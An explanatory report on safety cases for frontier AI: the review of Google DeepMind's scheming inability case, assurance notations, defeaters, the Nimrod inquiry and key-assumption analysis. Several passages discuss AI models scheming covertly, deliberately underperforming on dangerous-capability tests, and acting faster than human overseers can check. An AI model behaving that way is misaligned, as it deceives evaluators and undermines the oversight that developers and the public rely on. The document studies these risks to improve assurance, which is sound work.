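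Google DeepMind's safety case was to cover the model's immediate successors for four months, but the company did not name any observation that would end the case's validity sooner. The reviewers considered this a fundamental weakness because the company was working to improve the abilities that the model was supposed to lack. A model that understands its circumstances is a better assistant, and the planning and creativity that stealth requires are useful for ordinary work. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports a notable increase in scheming-related reasoning in Gemini 3 models compared with Gemini 2.5. That finding concerns the models' tendencies rather than their abilities, but it is a good reason not to apply the 2025 conclusion to a newer model.

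The reviewers also could not tell which decision the safety case supported. The company had cited the safety case in the document it published with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which suggests that the case played some part in the release. But the September 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* described its capability levels for misalignment as exploratory and did not tie any decision about acceptable risk to them. The reviewers listed fourteen purposes the company might have had for the safety case, from supporting a deployment decision to heading off regulation.

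They then judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision. If Google DeepMind meant it only as research, that standard was too strict, and leaving out some material, such as a full list of hazards, would not be a fault. The 2026 framework states more clearly that the company will treat a model's risk as acceptable for further development and deployment if the model reaches none of the capability levels, which now include one for stealth and situational awareness. A similar safety case written today would therefore support a real decision.

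Other organisations may also want to reuse a safety case for their own decisions. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and four new colleagues adapted the Gemini case for an imaginary robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots working alongside people. They had to withdraw the original premise about oversight and consider what to do about code already in products that customers have bought, a problem that internal use at Google DeepMind might never raise.

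### The comparison with human employees

The argument that a scheming model would need exceptional stealth assumes that humans under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. Google DeepMind reasoned that if only the most skilled humans could get past that oversight, a model under similar oversight would need the same skill.

The diagram lists "threat modelling and examples" as evidence for this premise, but Barrett and colleagues found neither in the paper. The closest they found was a short paragraph claiming that oversight had historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over the company. Barrett and colleagues called this an intuitive analogy and looked for counterexamples.

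On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers around the world. Estimated losses in the UK alone were $2 billion or more. On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the stock market within 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. In both cases, one bad change got through the ordinary checks without any need for stealth and reached a system where it could do enormous damage.

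Whether these cases refute the premise depends on what counts as severe harm, which Google DeepMind did not define. Under the reviewers' threshold of $1 billion, CrowdStrike caused severe harm and Knight Capital did not, so only one of the reviewers' two main examples counts. Google DeepMind describes severe harm as harm to humanity as a whole, so it could reply that neither example qualifies.

Google DeepMind could also object that both failures were accidents, whereas its premise was about sabotage. The objection is partly fair, because an accident does not show that a saboteur would go unnoticed for long. But the premise as written covers harm whatever the motive, and both accidents show that ordinary checks can miss a single disastrous change.

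Even if the premise were true of people, the argument would also have to assume that the company oversees AI models at least as closely as it oversees employees, and that models resemble people in the ways that matter for oversight. Google DeepMind itself noted that models can work faster than anyone can check, and that there are economic incentives to supervise them less. It listed these as *defeaters*, specific reasons why a step in the argument might be wrong, but said it still expected the safety case to hold in the near future. The reviewers objected that it had neither estimated the remaining risk nor explained why that risk was acceptable.

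They also disputed that a model needs both abilities to do severe harm. They thought one could be enough, for example if the model's users supplied information that it would otherwise have had to work out. They recommended that the company argue that the model has neither.

Google DeepMind does not appear to have published a reply to the review. The 2026 framework came out a few days before the review and covers some of the same subjects, but not the premise about employees.

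### The claim with every part filled in

The following version of the main claim is invented. The reviewers' threshold for severe harm and the four-month period come from the original, and the other details are examples of what Google DeepMind would have to supply.

> From 1 June to 30 September 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by scheming when research staff at Google DeepMind use it to write code and analyse experiments. We put the chance that this is wrong at less than 1 in 1,000. Severe harm means a single incident that causes more than 100 deaths, thousands of casualties or losses above $1 billion. Scheming means covertly pursuing goals we did not intend. The claim covers the March 2025 version of the model, with the tools, memory and monitoring listed in the appendix. It does not cover accidents, deliberate misuse, public release or use elsewhere in Google. We are relying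 on this claim to decide whether those staff may use the model until 30 September. We will withdraw the claim at once if the model, with the listed tools, passes our tests for either stealth or situational awareness.

The last sentence follows the reviewers' advice to argue that the model lacks both abilities, so evidence of either one would refute the claim. If an outside group ran the published tests in July with the listed tools attached, and the model passed the situational awareness tests, Google DeepMind would have to withdraw the claim before any harm had occurred. If a researcher's honest mistake with the model caused an outage like CrowdStrike's, the claim would still stand, but it openly excludes accidents, so nobody could have relied on it for protection against them.

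The new version covers much less than "could not cause severe harm". Google DeepMind would need separate claims for misuse, accidents and the rest of Google, each with its own evidence. It would also have to defend the figure of 1 in 1,000. Barrett and colleagues note that other industries typically require failure probabilities of around one in a billion for systems able to cause severe harm, and that testing a model's behaviour cannot show that the probability is that low. A reader might well decide that a risk of 1 in 1,000 is too high, but could not make that judgement from "almost certainly incapable", which gives no figure.

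## Finding and recording the assumptions

After stating its claim precisely, a developer still has to find out what the claim relies on. Writers leave out many assumptions because they take them for granted. Assurance engineers, who build and check safety cases, therefore set out the argument one step at a time and record the assumptions behind each step.

### Two notations

Engineers usually draw a safety argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. One common notation is *Goal Structuring Notation* (GSN), whose standard is ACWG's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard (Version 3)* (2021). Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in GSN.

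The tree has three kinds of element. A *goal* states a claim, a *strategy* explains how smaller goals support a larger one, and a *solution* points to evidence, such as a test report. Three more kinds sit beside the tree. A *context* element defines a term or describes the setting, and a *justification* gives the reason for a choice the writer made. Astah's *Model Elements in GSN*, the manual for a drawing tool, defines an *assumption* as "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement". Adelard, which makes another such tool, adds that an assumption can mark something another party has to deal with. A developer might assume that any hospital using its model has a doctor check the model's advice.

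The other common notation is *Claims–Arguments–Evidence* (CAE). *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an argument as the rule that connects a claim to the evidence or to smaller claims. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a stricter form in which most arguments also have a *side-claim*, often called a warrant, that states what has to be true for the argument to work. The argument has a gap if the smaller claims and the side-claim could all be true while the larger claim was false.

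The table shows one inability argument in both notations. It uses the example of the hypothetical developer whose model scored 22 per cent on a laboratory troubleshooting test. The developer promised to withdraw its claim if anyone got the model to score above 40 per cent.

| Part of the argument | In GSN | In CAE with side-claims |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | Goal: the model gives people without laboratory training no meaningful help towards making a biological weapon | Claim: the same |
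| Setting | Context: people use the model through the developer's own service | Part of the main claim |
| First step | Strategy: argue that the model is too weak at troubleshooting to help | Argument: replace the claim about weapons with one about troubleshooting |
| Support for the first step | Justification: experts say untrained people fail mostly at troubleshooting | Side-claim: a model that cannot score above 40 per cent cannot give meaningful help |
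| Smaller claim | Goal: nobody can get the model above 40 per cent | Claim: the same |
| Support for the second step | Assumption: the tests brought out the most the model can do | Side-claim: the tests came within 18 points of the most anyone can get from the model |
| Evidence | Solution: the test report, with a score of 22 per cent | Evidence: the same |

The justification in the GSN version is true and relevant, but it doesn't by itself establish the conclusion. Even if experts are right that untrained people fail mostly at troubleshooting, a model that scores 35 per cent might still help them enough to succeed. The writer of the CAE version had to state the missing assumption, that no score up to 40 per cent is enough to help. A GSN writer could record the same assumption, but the diagram doesn't look incomplete without it.

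Side-claims can be as empty as any other condition. "The evidence is sufficient for the claim" would complete any step in any argument.

### Where assumptions hide

Definitions often hide assumptions. A developer's main claim might define "meaningful help" as doubling a beginner's chance of success, while a later part of the argument counts any improvement in a test score as help. Google DeepMind's case about scheming defined situational awareness as three abilities. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* includes a trial safety case for an imaginary robotics company, which flags that definition as an assumption because nobody had shown that the three abilities covered all of situational awareness.

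Assumptions are easy to miss in context elements because they look like background. "People use the model through the developer's own service" describes the setting, but it also assumes that nobody steals the model. The robotics trial turned up a larger example. Google DeepMind's claim relied on oversight inside the company, which a customer that buys the model doesn't get. This suggests that the supposed inability argument was really an argument about controls. The trial led to a recommendation that AI developers give customers a list of the conditions under which a safety claim holds, as suppliers of railway and car components already do.

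Other assumptions connect a test result to what people take it to mean. Bloomfield and Rushby separate the *measured claim*, such as "the model scored 22 per cent", from the *useful claim*, such as "nobody can get the model above 40 per cent". Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) give an example from cybersecurity in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. They expand the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, which Feakins and colleagues later criticised for resting directly on evidence. In the hypothetical expanded version, no new kind of attack has ever cost more than $1 billion in the seven days after its detection, so an AI-enabled attack won't either. This inference assumes that AI-enabled attacks do damage no faster than earlier ones, and it leaves out any damage done before detection.

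The most dangerous assumption may be that a list of hazards is complete. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft has crashed because its makers failed to build what the safety requirements specified. They trace the accidents to requirements that did not cover every hazard, as with the fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers had not dealt with the failure of a single sensor. Feakins and colleagues offer a GSN argument that a frontier AI system will not have a catastrophic impact, and support it by examining two hazards: deceptive models, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They present these as examples, so a developer that copied the diagram unchanged would be assuming that nothing else could cause a catastrophe.

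### A procedure for extracting them

A reader can find the assumptions in an argument by asking, at each step, what would have to be false for the evidence to hold and the conclusion to fail. In the invented example, this means asking how the model could really have scored 22 per cent and still have helped a beginner to make a weapon. Each way that could happen reveals an assumption.

| How the model could help despite its score | What the argument assumes |
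|---|---|
| It recognised the test and did badly on purpose | The model tries as hard in tests as it does for users |
| Somebody trained it further on laboratory manuals | Nobody can do this, or it adds no more than 18 points |
| It helped the beginner obtain materials | Beginners who have the materials still fail at troubleshooting |
| The beginner also used a second model | No combination of available tools does much better than this model alone |
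| A score of 22 per cent was already enough | Meaningful help needs a score above 40 per cent |

The writer then writes each assumption next to the step that depends on it, and repeats the process for the smaller claims, the definitions and the context. The search ends when nobody can think of another way for the step to fail, so the list of assumptions depends on who is asked.

The people who built the argument are poorly placed to find its flaws, because they want it to succeed. Barrett and colleagues recommend giving that job to other people, first within the team, then elsewhere in the organisation, and finally outside it. They compare this to a trial, in which nobody expects the defence lawyer to be impartial because a prosecutor argues the other side. External reviewers have found serious faults, including that a missile defence system could launch by accident. Barrett and colleagues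 also suggest a *pre-mortem*, in which the team imagines that the safety case has failed and works out the most likely reason.

Developers should keep an assumption in the record after withdrawing it. The robotics safety case still includes the assumption that oversight works as well on AI as on people, but marks it as withdrawn and points to its replacement. Later readers can then see that the argument changed and check whether anything else still relies on the old assumption.

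### Assurance 2.0 and its defeaters

Writing an assumption down does not show that it is true. *Assurance 2.0*, a method Bloomfield and Rushby developed from CAE, also requires the writer to record defeaters, which are doubts that can attach to any part of the tree and can have their own evidence. GSN allows the same. In its guide to the notation, the German research institute fortiss notes that a defeater can challenge context and assumptions as well as goals.

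Suppose a developer claims that it would take a dangerous model offline within a day, and cites a successful test of its shutdown procedure. A *rebutting* defeater contradicts the claim, for example with records of a real shutdown that took three days. An *undermining* defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence itself, perhaps that nobody timed the test. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to think that the evidence, even if sound, doesn't support the claim. For example, staff who followed the procedure in a test might hesitate when a real shutdown would cut off paying customers. Barrett and colleagues include a similar doubt in their cybersecurity example, where evidence suggests that the company would not follow its procedure under pressure.

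The developer has to refute each defeater or accept it as a *residual doubt*. To accept one, it must assess how likely the problem is and how much harm it could do, and only negligible risks should remain. Until the developer does either, the step and every claim that depends on it, up to the main claim, count as "unsupported".

The aim is *indefeasible* confidence, which means that no credible new information would change the decision. An indefeasible claim can still be falsifiable, meaning that some observation would contradict it. The developer has looked hard for such an observation and has good reason to think that none will turn up.

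Few arguments about frontier AI could currently meet this standard. Bloomfield and Rushby think that the usual methods of testing AI models, such as having people try to make them misbehave, give very low confidence. Barrett and colleagues calculated that to be 95 per cent sure of a fragment of argument with only seven parts, a developer would need to be 99.3 per cent sure of each part.

Barrett and colleagues also found a doubt that a developer could not easily accept or refute. Nobody can test a model for attacks that nobody has thought of, so their example relies on monitoring to catch new kinds of attack after release. The doubt is that monitoring might miss some. To accept it, the developer would have to estimate the harm from attacks it cannot describe. They suggest relying more on *resilience*, the ability to limit damage and recover from it, which depends less on predicting the attack.

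### Defeaters in two AI safety cases

Barrett and colleagues drew up a checklist for developers who claim that a model cannot help with cyberattacks. It lists possible defeaters in four groups: faulty reasoning, uncertainty about the future, gaps in the analysis, and the biases of the people doing the analysis. Each entry has a question, an example, and a box to tick.

The most useful questions make the developer check a specific part of the argument. One is whether any part of the case relies on the conclusion it is supposed to support. The example given is a test whose designers had assumed that AI systems lack the ability in question. Another question is whether key terms keep the same meaning throughout. The question about "unknown unknowns" is weaker, because a developer need only acknowledge that some risks are inherently unpredictable, and could do so by adding that some risk will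 always remain. The accompanying example is better because it includes a plan to monitor for unforeseen risks.

Barrett and colleagues also tried to estimate how likely eight published defeaters were to hold. They used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to play experts in different fields and revise their answers over several rounds. Seven of the eight defeaters received estimates between 62 and 73 per cent, including the objection that developers have incentives not to shut a model down. The answers varied little over ten runs, and Barrett and colleagues count this in the method's favour. However, copies of one model share its blind spots, so they could agree and still be wrong.

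The robotics trial, from August 2026, shows what a developer's record of defeaters might look like. The imaginary company wants to claim that its coding agent has a less than 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. Unacceptable harm means any death, more than one casualty or a loss above $10 million. A table lists 18 defeaters with their status and severity. One no longer applies because the writers replaced the step it challenged. They had refuted none of the others and marked most of them "open".

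Two entries in the table are labelled "acknowledged, unresolved". One is that the AI may act faster than anyone overseeing it can respond, which has a high severity rating. The other is that one of the planned controls has no precedent in any industry, so nobody knows how well it should work. One of the open defeaters is the objection that nobody had explained where the figure of 1 in 10,000 came from.

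### Does listing a doubt strengthen the case?

The robotics case treats an open defeater as a place where the case needs more evidence or argument, not as a sign that it will fail. This is reasonable for the decision the case supports. By the end of the trial, the imaginary company was deciding only whether to pay for more safety work, and the case did not claim that the agent was ready to use. For that decision, the 17 unresolved doubts show what work to fund. If the company were deciding whether to let the agent write code for robots, the same doubts would be a reason to refuse, because under the rules of Assurance 2.0 they would leave the main claim unsupported.

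Listing a doubt can make readers trust the writers more, because it shows that they looked for problems and reported what they found, but it gives no extra reason to believe the claim. Readers can easily confuse trust in the writers with support for the claim, and a developer can benefit from this confusion by publishing a frank list of doubts and then acting as if it had answered them. The word "acknowledged" makes this easier, because it describes only what the writer has done, not the risk.

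Barrett and colleagues leave open whether refuting a defeater should raise confidence in a claim or only restore it to where it was before anyone raised the doubt. If refutation always raised confidence, a developer could strengthen its case by inventing weak objections and refuting them.

A reader can judge whether a listed doubt affected a decision by asking what the developer would have decided without it. The doubt might have led the developer to restrict the model's use, delay a release or pay for a new test. If it changed nothing, listing it shows only that someone knew about it.

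### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. The original manufacturer had finished a safety case for the aircraft the year before. The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to passages from the official inquiry quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

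The inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had left 40 per cent of the hazards in the safety case "Open" and another 30 per cent "Unclassified", according to a summary in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The aircraft kept flying with these hazards unresolved. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) told a conference of nuclear engineers that the hazard that destroyed the aircraft was among those nobody had properly dealt with.

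The inquiry blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The people preparing the safety case believed they already knew the answer, so they treated the work as paperwork. Asking how the Nimrod could be unsafe despite its flying record would have exposed what they were assuming. Thirty years of flights were good evidence about the future only if the aircraft and its use had stayed much the same. The aircraft were ageing, the air force was using them more heavily, and there had been fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s.

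The crews and engineers who worked with the aircraft could have pointed this out, but none of them had helped write the safety case, and few knew it existed. Haddon-Cave recalled that officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation.

He also warned that complex GSN diagrams gave people false comfort. He had seen some that were several yards long. He recommended an article by the safety engineer Tim Kelly, which describes a diagram containing the claim that "all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" and a reference to a separate log, where the picture is less simple. An AI developer could make the same mistake by summarising its tests in one confident sentence and leaving the doubts in an appendix.

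Haddon-Cave still called safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. He proposed renaming them "risk cases" to make clear that they were meant to manage risk, not assume safety. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. It kept safety cases, and its current guidance on aircraft, *MASSC Issue 3*, has a chapter on safety-case pitfalls that draws on the Nimrod.

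### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the problem affects safety cases in general. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) summarises her objection that people who set out to make such an argument look for evidence that supports it. This *confirmation bias* can affect even honest and careful engineers. On this view, a longer list of assumptions would not help much, because the same people would choose what to put on it.

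Defenders of safety cases mostly accept that confirmation bias is a real danger. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some criticisms of safety cases, such as the idea that engineers write them only at the end of development, but find this concern credible. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports that researchers have found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias. One participant in an online discussion, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, disagreed. He had seen no systematic bias among safety-case assessors, and knew companies that presented the same case for the same equipment to those assessors and to civil aviation authorities. That is one person's impression, and it concerns the assessors, whereas Leveson's objection is mainly about the people who write the case.

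Peter Wilkinson, who helped develop the safety case rules for North Sea oil platforms, replied to Leveson in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. He disputed her statement that industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates, because she gave no source for it. He also thought she relied too heavily on the Nimrod. A 2003 review of published studies found good support for the view that safety cases helped offshore companies identify and control hazards, in some instances because nobody had examined the work so systematically before. But he agreed that the evidence was thin, since major accidents are rare and it is hard to show that a document prevented one.

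Bloomfield and Rushby name complacency and confirmation bias as the main hazards in assurance, and designed Assurance 2.0 partly to counter them. Besides recording defeaters, they recommend writing a *counter-case*, a full argument that the system is unsafe. This makes the writers look for evidence against safety, but a developer that wants a particular answer can still weaken the counter-case by assigning it to its most junior employee.

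Wilkinson proposes to counter confirmation bias with a regulator that rigorously challenges every safety case. This works only if someone outside the company has the expertise to find the weak assumptions and the authority to reject the case. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines give the company's own leaders the power to stop a training run. The external reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case had the expertise to find assumptions that the company had not defended, but they had no authority to make it respond.

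## Picking out the assumptions that the decision depends on

A thorough search for assumptions can produce a list too long to use. Suppose a developer's risk report lists 40 assumptions in the order its staff thought of them. Three could determine whether the release is safe, and the other 37 hardly matter. A board member with an hour to read the list could spend a minute and a half on each assumption and still not know which three to question. If one of the three then failed, the developer could truthfully say that it had disclosed the assumption.

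A report needs to identify the *key assumptions*, whose failure would change the decision that the claim supports. METR calls these assumptions load-bearing and has asked developers to say in their risk reports which evidence is critical.

To find out whether an assumption is key, the developer can suppose that the assumption is false and work out whether to change the release plan, for example by delaying the release, restricting access or adding a safeguard. If the plan should change, the assumption is key. The answer depends on the decision, so an assumption that is key to a worldwide release may not matter to a trial in one office.

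The developer also has to know how much risk would change its decision. If it would release the model no matter which assumptions failed, none of them is key, and the safety claim doesn't affect the decision.

### Assumption-based planning

RAND, an American research organisation, developed a version of this test for the US Army at the end of the Cold War. The Army was trying to plan up to thirty years ahead, and forecasts that extended current trends had become unreliable. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes a method in which planners start with the assumptions behind an existing plan rather than with a forecast. An assumption is important if its being false would require significant changes to the plan.

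By this definition, an assumption can matter a great deal to an organisation without being important to its plan. The Army assumed that it would fight alongside other countries' forces, and had spent a lot of money and energy preparing for it. But its plan would have stayed the same if it had to fight alone, so the assumption was not important. The Army's assumption that American long-range weapons would be effective was important, because the plan would have been in serious trouble without them.

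The RAND team and the plan's writers agreed on a list of 23 assumptions. Fifteen appeared in the Army's documents, and the team had to infer the other eight. Of the nine that the team published as examples, only the inferred ones were arguably important to the plan.

Planners then look for assumptions that are *vulnerable*, meaning that some plausible event could make them false within the period the plan covers. In a later book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar gives the example of planning a romantic dinner. The plan fails if the guest can't come, so the guest's availability is a load-bearing assumption. It is vulnerable on a first date but fairly safe for a spouse's birthday. Planners concentrate on assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. For an AI developer, the assumption that nobody will find a better way to prompt its model may be safe over a week but vulnerable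 over six months.

Dewar and colleagues suggest shortening a list that is still too long by raising the standard for what counts as important. They advise planners to keep an assumption if in doubt, and to drop important ones only with the authority of the organisation's leaders. In an AI company, the second rule would prevent the people writing a safety case from quietly removing an assumption that the executives approving the release would have wanted to see.

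### Key assumptions in nuclear risk assessment

RAND's planners had to judge what counted as a significant change, whereas nuclear engineers can often compare a risk estimate with a numerical limit. They use *probabilistic risk assessment*, which combines the chances of equipment failures and human mistakes to estimate, for example, how often a reactor's core will be damaged.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes guidance on the assumptions behind these estimates. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) calls an assumption "key" if it could affect the results used in a decision, and so influence the decision.

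The analyst begins by removing assumptions that have nothing to do with the decision. If a plant's operator wants permission to keep a backup diesel generator out of service for longer, the relevant assumptions are mostly about accidents in which the plant loses outside power. The analyst can also set aside a choice of method if experts have reviewed the method and the industry has widely adopted it. AI developers have few methods this well established, so they can seldom do this.

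The analyst tests each remaining assumption by supposing the worst case. If the assumption concerns a single event, such as a pump failure, the analyst treats the event as certain and recalculates the total risk. In one example from the guidance, the estimated rate of core damage is 3 in 100,000 per year and the limit is 5 in 100,000, so an assumption about an event is potentially key if making the event certain would multiply the estimate by more than about 1.7. If the total stays within the limit when the event is treated as certain, a better estimate of the event's probability could not change the decision.

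If the total exceeds the limit, the analyst calculates how probable the event would have to be to bring the total exactly to the limit, then looks for credible evidence that the probability could be that high. This is often easier than estimating the probability, because the analyst only needs to know whether it is above or below the threshold.

A short list of key assumptions also saves reviewers time. NRC's *RG 1.200* lets the commission's staff skip an in-depth review of the whole risk model and concentrate on the key assumptions and any areas that concerned peer reviewers. The peer reviewers are a useful safeguard, because a plant's owner could otherwise keep a weak assumption from being reviewed by leaving it off the list.

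Few AI developers have a risk model detailed enough for these calculations, but they can still ask whether their decision would change if an assumption were completely wrong. A developer that relies on monitoring can ask whether it would still release the model if the monitoring caught nothing. If it would, it doesn't need to settle whether the monitoring catches 95 or 99 per cent of dangerous requests.

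### Assumption deviation risk

Two analysts can give the same probability for very different reasons. *Risk Management*, a set of slides by Terje Aven, a risk researcher at the University of Stavanger in Norway, helps show why this matters with the example of a dice game. The player throws a die, winning 6 on any number from one to five and losing 24 on a six. With a fair die, the player gains 1 per throw on average. But a man called John is offering the game, and the die may not be fair. If it lands on six more than one time in five, the player loses on average and should refuse to play.

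Someone who has tested hundreds of John's dice and found one in twenty loaded would put the chance that a die is loaded at 5 per cent. Someone who has only just met John might guess the same figure, but has far less reason to rely on it and would learn more by testing the die before playing.

*Practical implications of the new risk perspectives* (Aven, 2013) introduced the term *assumption deviation risk* for the risk that reality differs from what an analyst assumed. The analyst rates how likely a deviation is, what effect it would have, and how strong the knowledge behind these judgements is. *Risk assessment and risk management* (Aven, 2016), a later review of the field, lists some signs of strong knowledge: well-justified assumptions, plenty of relevant data, agreement among experts and a good understanding of the phenomena. An AI developer's estimate of the chance that its model hides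 its abilities in tests would probably fall short on most of these, and a reader should know that before relying on the estimate.

Rating every possible deviation from every assumption would take too long. Khorsandi and Aven (2017), in *Incorporating assumption deviation risk in quantitative risk assessments*, shorten the work by starting from the safety objective and asking how large a deviation would violate it.

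Bani-Mustafa, Flage and colleagues, in *An extended method for evaluating assumptions deviations in quantitative risk assessment*, tried a version of this on a simplified model of flooding at a nuclear power plant. For each of ten assumptions, experts from the French electricity company EDF estimated how far the true value might differ from the assumed one. The researchers compared this with the difference that would push the estimated risk over a limit.

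One assumption was that engineers could estimate the probability of extreme floods by extrapolating from smaller ones, although floods that large had never occurred. The experts believed the true value could be 50 per cent higher than the model assumed. An increase of about 24 per cent would have been enough to exceed the limit, so the researchers rated the assumption "very critical". They had chosen the limit for illustration, so the rating does not show that the plant was unsafe.

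Four of the ten assumptions were very critical and two were not critical. The researchers put the other four on a "waiting list". These four probably made the risk look higher than it was, but the experts' knowledge about them was weak. An analyst may rely on an assumption on the waiting list only if all the others are "not critical", so none of the four was ready to use.

Bani-Mustafa and colleagues also found that cautious assumptions, which people tend to regard as harmless, need checking because they can bias comparisons. If a developer makes realistic assumptions about one safeguard and very pessimistic assumptions about another, the second may look worse even if it is better. The developer's caution could then lead it to choose the more dangerous option.

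### An example with three assumptions

In this invented example, a developer is deciding whether to release a model that is good at finding security flaws. It will release the model only if there is less than a 1 per cent chance that, within a year of release, someone uses the model to help carry out a cyberattack that causes losses above $1 billion. The developer puts the probability at 0.2 per cent if all its assumptions hold. It then estimates what would happen if each of its three main assumptions failed.

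| Assumption | Chance that it fails | Risk of an attack if it fails | Percentage points added to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Customers install security updates within a week | 10 per cent | 0.3 per cent | 0.01 |
| B. Nobody steals the model | 2 per cent | 20 per cent | 0.40 |
| C. The tests brought out the most the model can do | 20 per cent | 4 per cent | 0.76 |

The last column gives the chance that an assumption fails multiplied by the extra risk if it does. Theft, for example, has a 2 per cent chance and would raise the risk from 0.2 to 20 per cent, so it adds 2 per cent of 19.8 percentage points, or about 0.40. If no two assumptions fail together, the total risk is 0.2 + 0.01 + 0.40 + 0.76, or about 1.37 per cent. The developer should not release the model yet, although a reader who saw only the 0.2 per cent figure would think the risk was well below the acceptable level.

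A reader learns much more from these estimates than from a bare list of assumptions. Without the third column, a cautious reader would have to assume that every failure leads to harm, as in the earlier upper-limit calculation, and could not rule out a risk of about 32 per cent.

The table also shows why the developer has to consider probability and effect together. Late updates by customers are five times as likely as theft of the model, but they add almost nothing to the risk. If the developer ranked its assumptions only by how likely they were to fail, it would put late updates above theft.

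Assumption C, which concerns testing, adds the most to the estimated risk, so the developer hires an outside team to spend a month looking for dangerous abilities that the earlier tests missed. If the team finds one, assumption C has failed, the risk is at least 4 per cent, and the developer should not release the model. If the team finds nothing, the developer lowers its estimate of the chance that C is false from 20 to 5 per cent, which is reasonable only if the team had about a four in five chance of finding a missed ability. Assumption C then adds 0.19 percentage points instead of 0.76, and the total risk falls to about 0.80 per cent, below the limit.

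The developer can now leave updates out of its summary. Even if every customer installed them late, the total would be only about 0.89 per cent. The summary might read:

> We estimate the risk of a major attack at 0.8 per cent, against a limit of 1 per cent. The estimate depends on nobody stealing the model and on our tests and the outside team's having brought out the most it can do. If either assumption is false, we should not have released the model.

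### Guesses, shared causes and small risks

The example's figures look more exact than they would be in practice. Nobody has a long record of frontier model thefts from which to calculate a probability of 2 per cent, and the developer may have chosen that number because it seemed about right. Aven warns in his 2016 review that a single probability can suggest more knowledge than the analyst has, and describes ranges as one alternative.

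Suppose that, after the outside team's work, the developer puts the chance of a theft between 1 and 5 per cent, and the chance that its tests missed something between 3 and 10 per cent. The total risk is then between about 0.5 and 1.6 per cent, so the developer can no longer say whether it is within the limit. If the chance of a theft is 2 per cent, the total stays just below 1 per cent across the whole range for the chance that the tests missed something. If the chance that the tests missed something is 5 per cent, the total goes over the limit once the chance of a theft passes about 3 per cent. The developer should therefore stop testing the model's abilities for now and find out how secure its computers are.

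The nuclear method of looking for a threshold is useful here because the developer only needs good evidence that the chance of a theft is below 3 per cent, not proof that it is exactly 2 per cent. If its security staff can't rule out 4 per cent, the case for release fails, even if 2 per cent is their best guess.

The calculation also left out the possibility that the assumptions fail together. The two failures are probably connected, because a group able to steal the model may also have the skill to train it further and bring out abilities that the tests missed. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that both assumptions fail, and that the risk of a major attack is 60 per cent if they do. If each assumption's overall chance of failing stays the same, the total risk rises from 0.80 to about 1.16 per cent, which is over the limit again.

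Drouin and colleagues deal with this by grouping assumptions that share a cause or affect the same safety function, and supposing that the whole group is false at once. Their guidance gives the example of a nuclear plant that has lost outside power. Many backup generators need battery power to start, and the batteries last longer if staff switch off unneeded equipment. An analyst who checked the assumptions about staff, batteries and generators separately could conclude that none was a problem and miss the danger of all three failing together.

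Two reliability estimates can be wrong in the same way even when the equipment has no shared cause of failure. Drouin and colleagues describe a system that fails only if two similar valves both fail to open. Engineers estimate the reliability of both valves from the same data, so if they are too optimistic about one, they are too optimistic about the other. In this example, treating the two estimates as unrelated understates the average chance of a double failure by a factor of about 2.7. An AI developer that uses one set of tests to judge two safeguards could make the same error.

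The flooding study does not solve this problem because it varies one assumption at a time, a limitation Bani-Mustafa and colleagues acknowledge. A checklist from the Norwegian oil and gas industry, which Aven reproduces in his slides, includes an instruction to consider deviations from several assumptions at once as well as one by one. With forty assumptions there are 780 pairs, so in practice analysts have to decide which combinations are plausible.

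Minor assumptions can also add up. Late updates add only 0.01 percentage points to the risk, and the developer has about 0.2 points to spare after the outside team's work. Twenty-one more assumptions of the same size would use up that margin if their effects added together. None of them could change the decision alone, so testing them one at a time would not reveal the problem. The developer should therefore estimate the combined effect of everything it leaves out of the summary and report that figure there.

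The full list belongs in an appendix, with the estimate for each assumption and the reason for leaving it out of the summary. Outside reviewers can then challenge the selection, which makes it harder for the developer to hide an awkward assumption among the minor ones. The developer also needs the list, because a minor assumption can become key when circumstances change. For example, suppose the developer started selling the model to power stations, where a late update might raise the risk of a major attack to 10 per cent. Assumption A would then add about 1 percentage point on its own, and the developer would have to move it into the summary.

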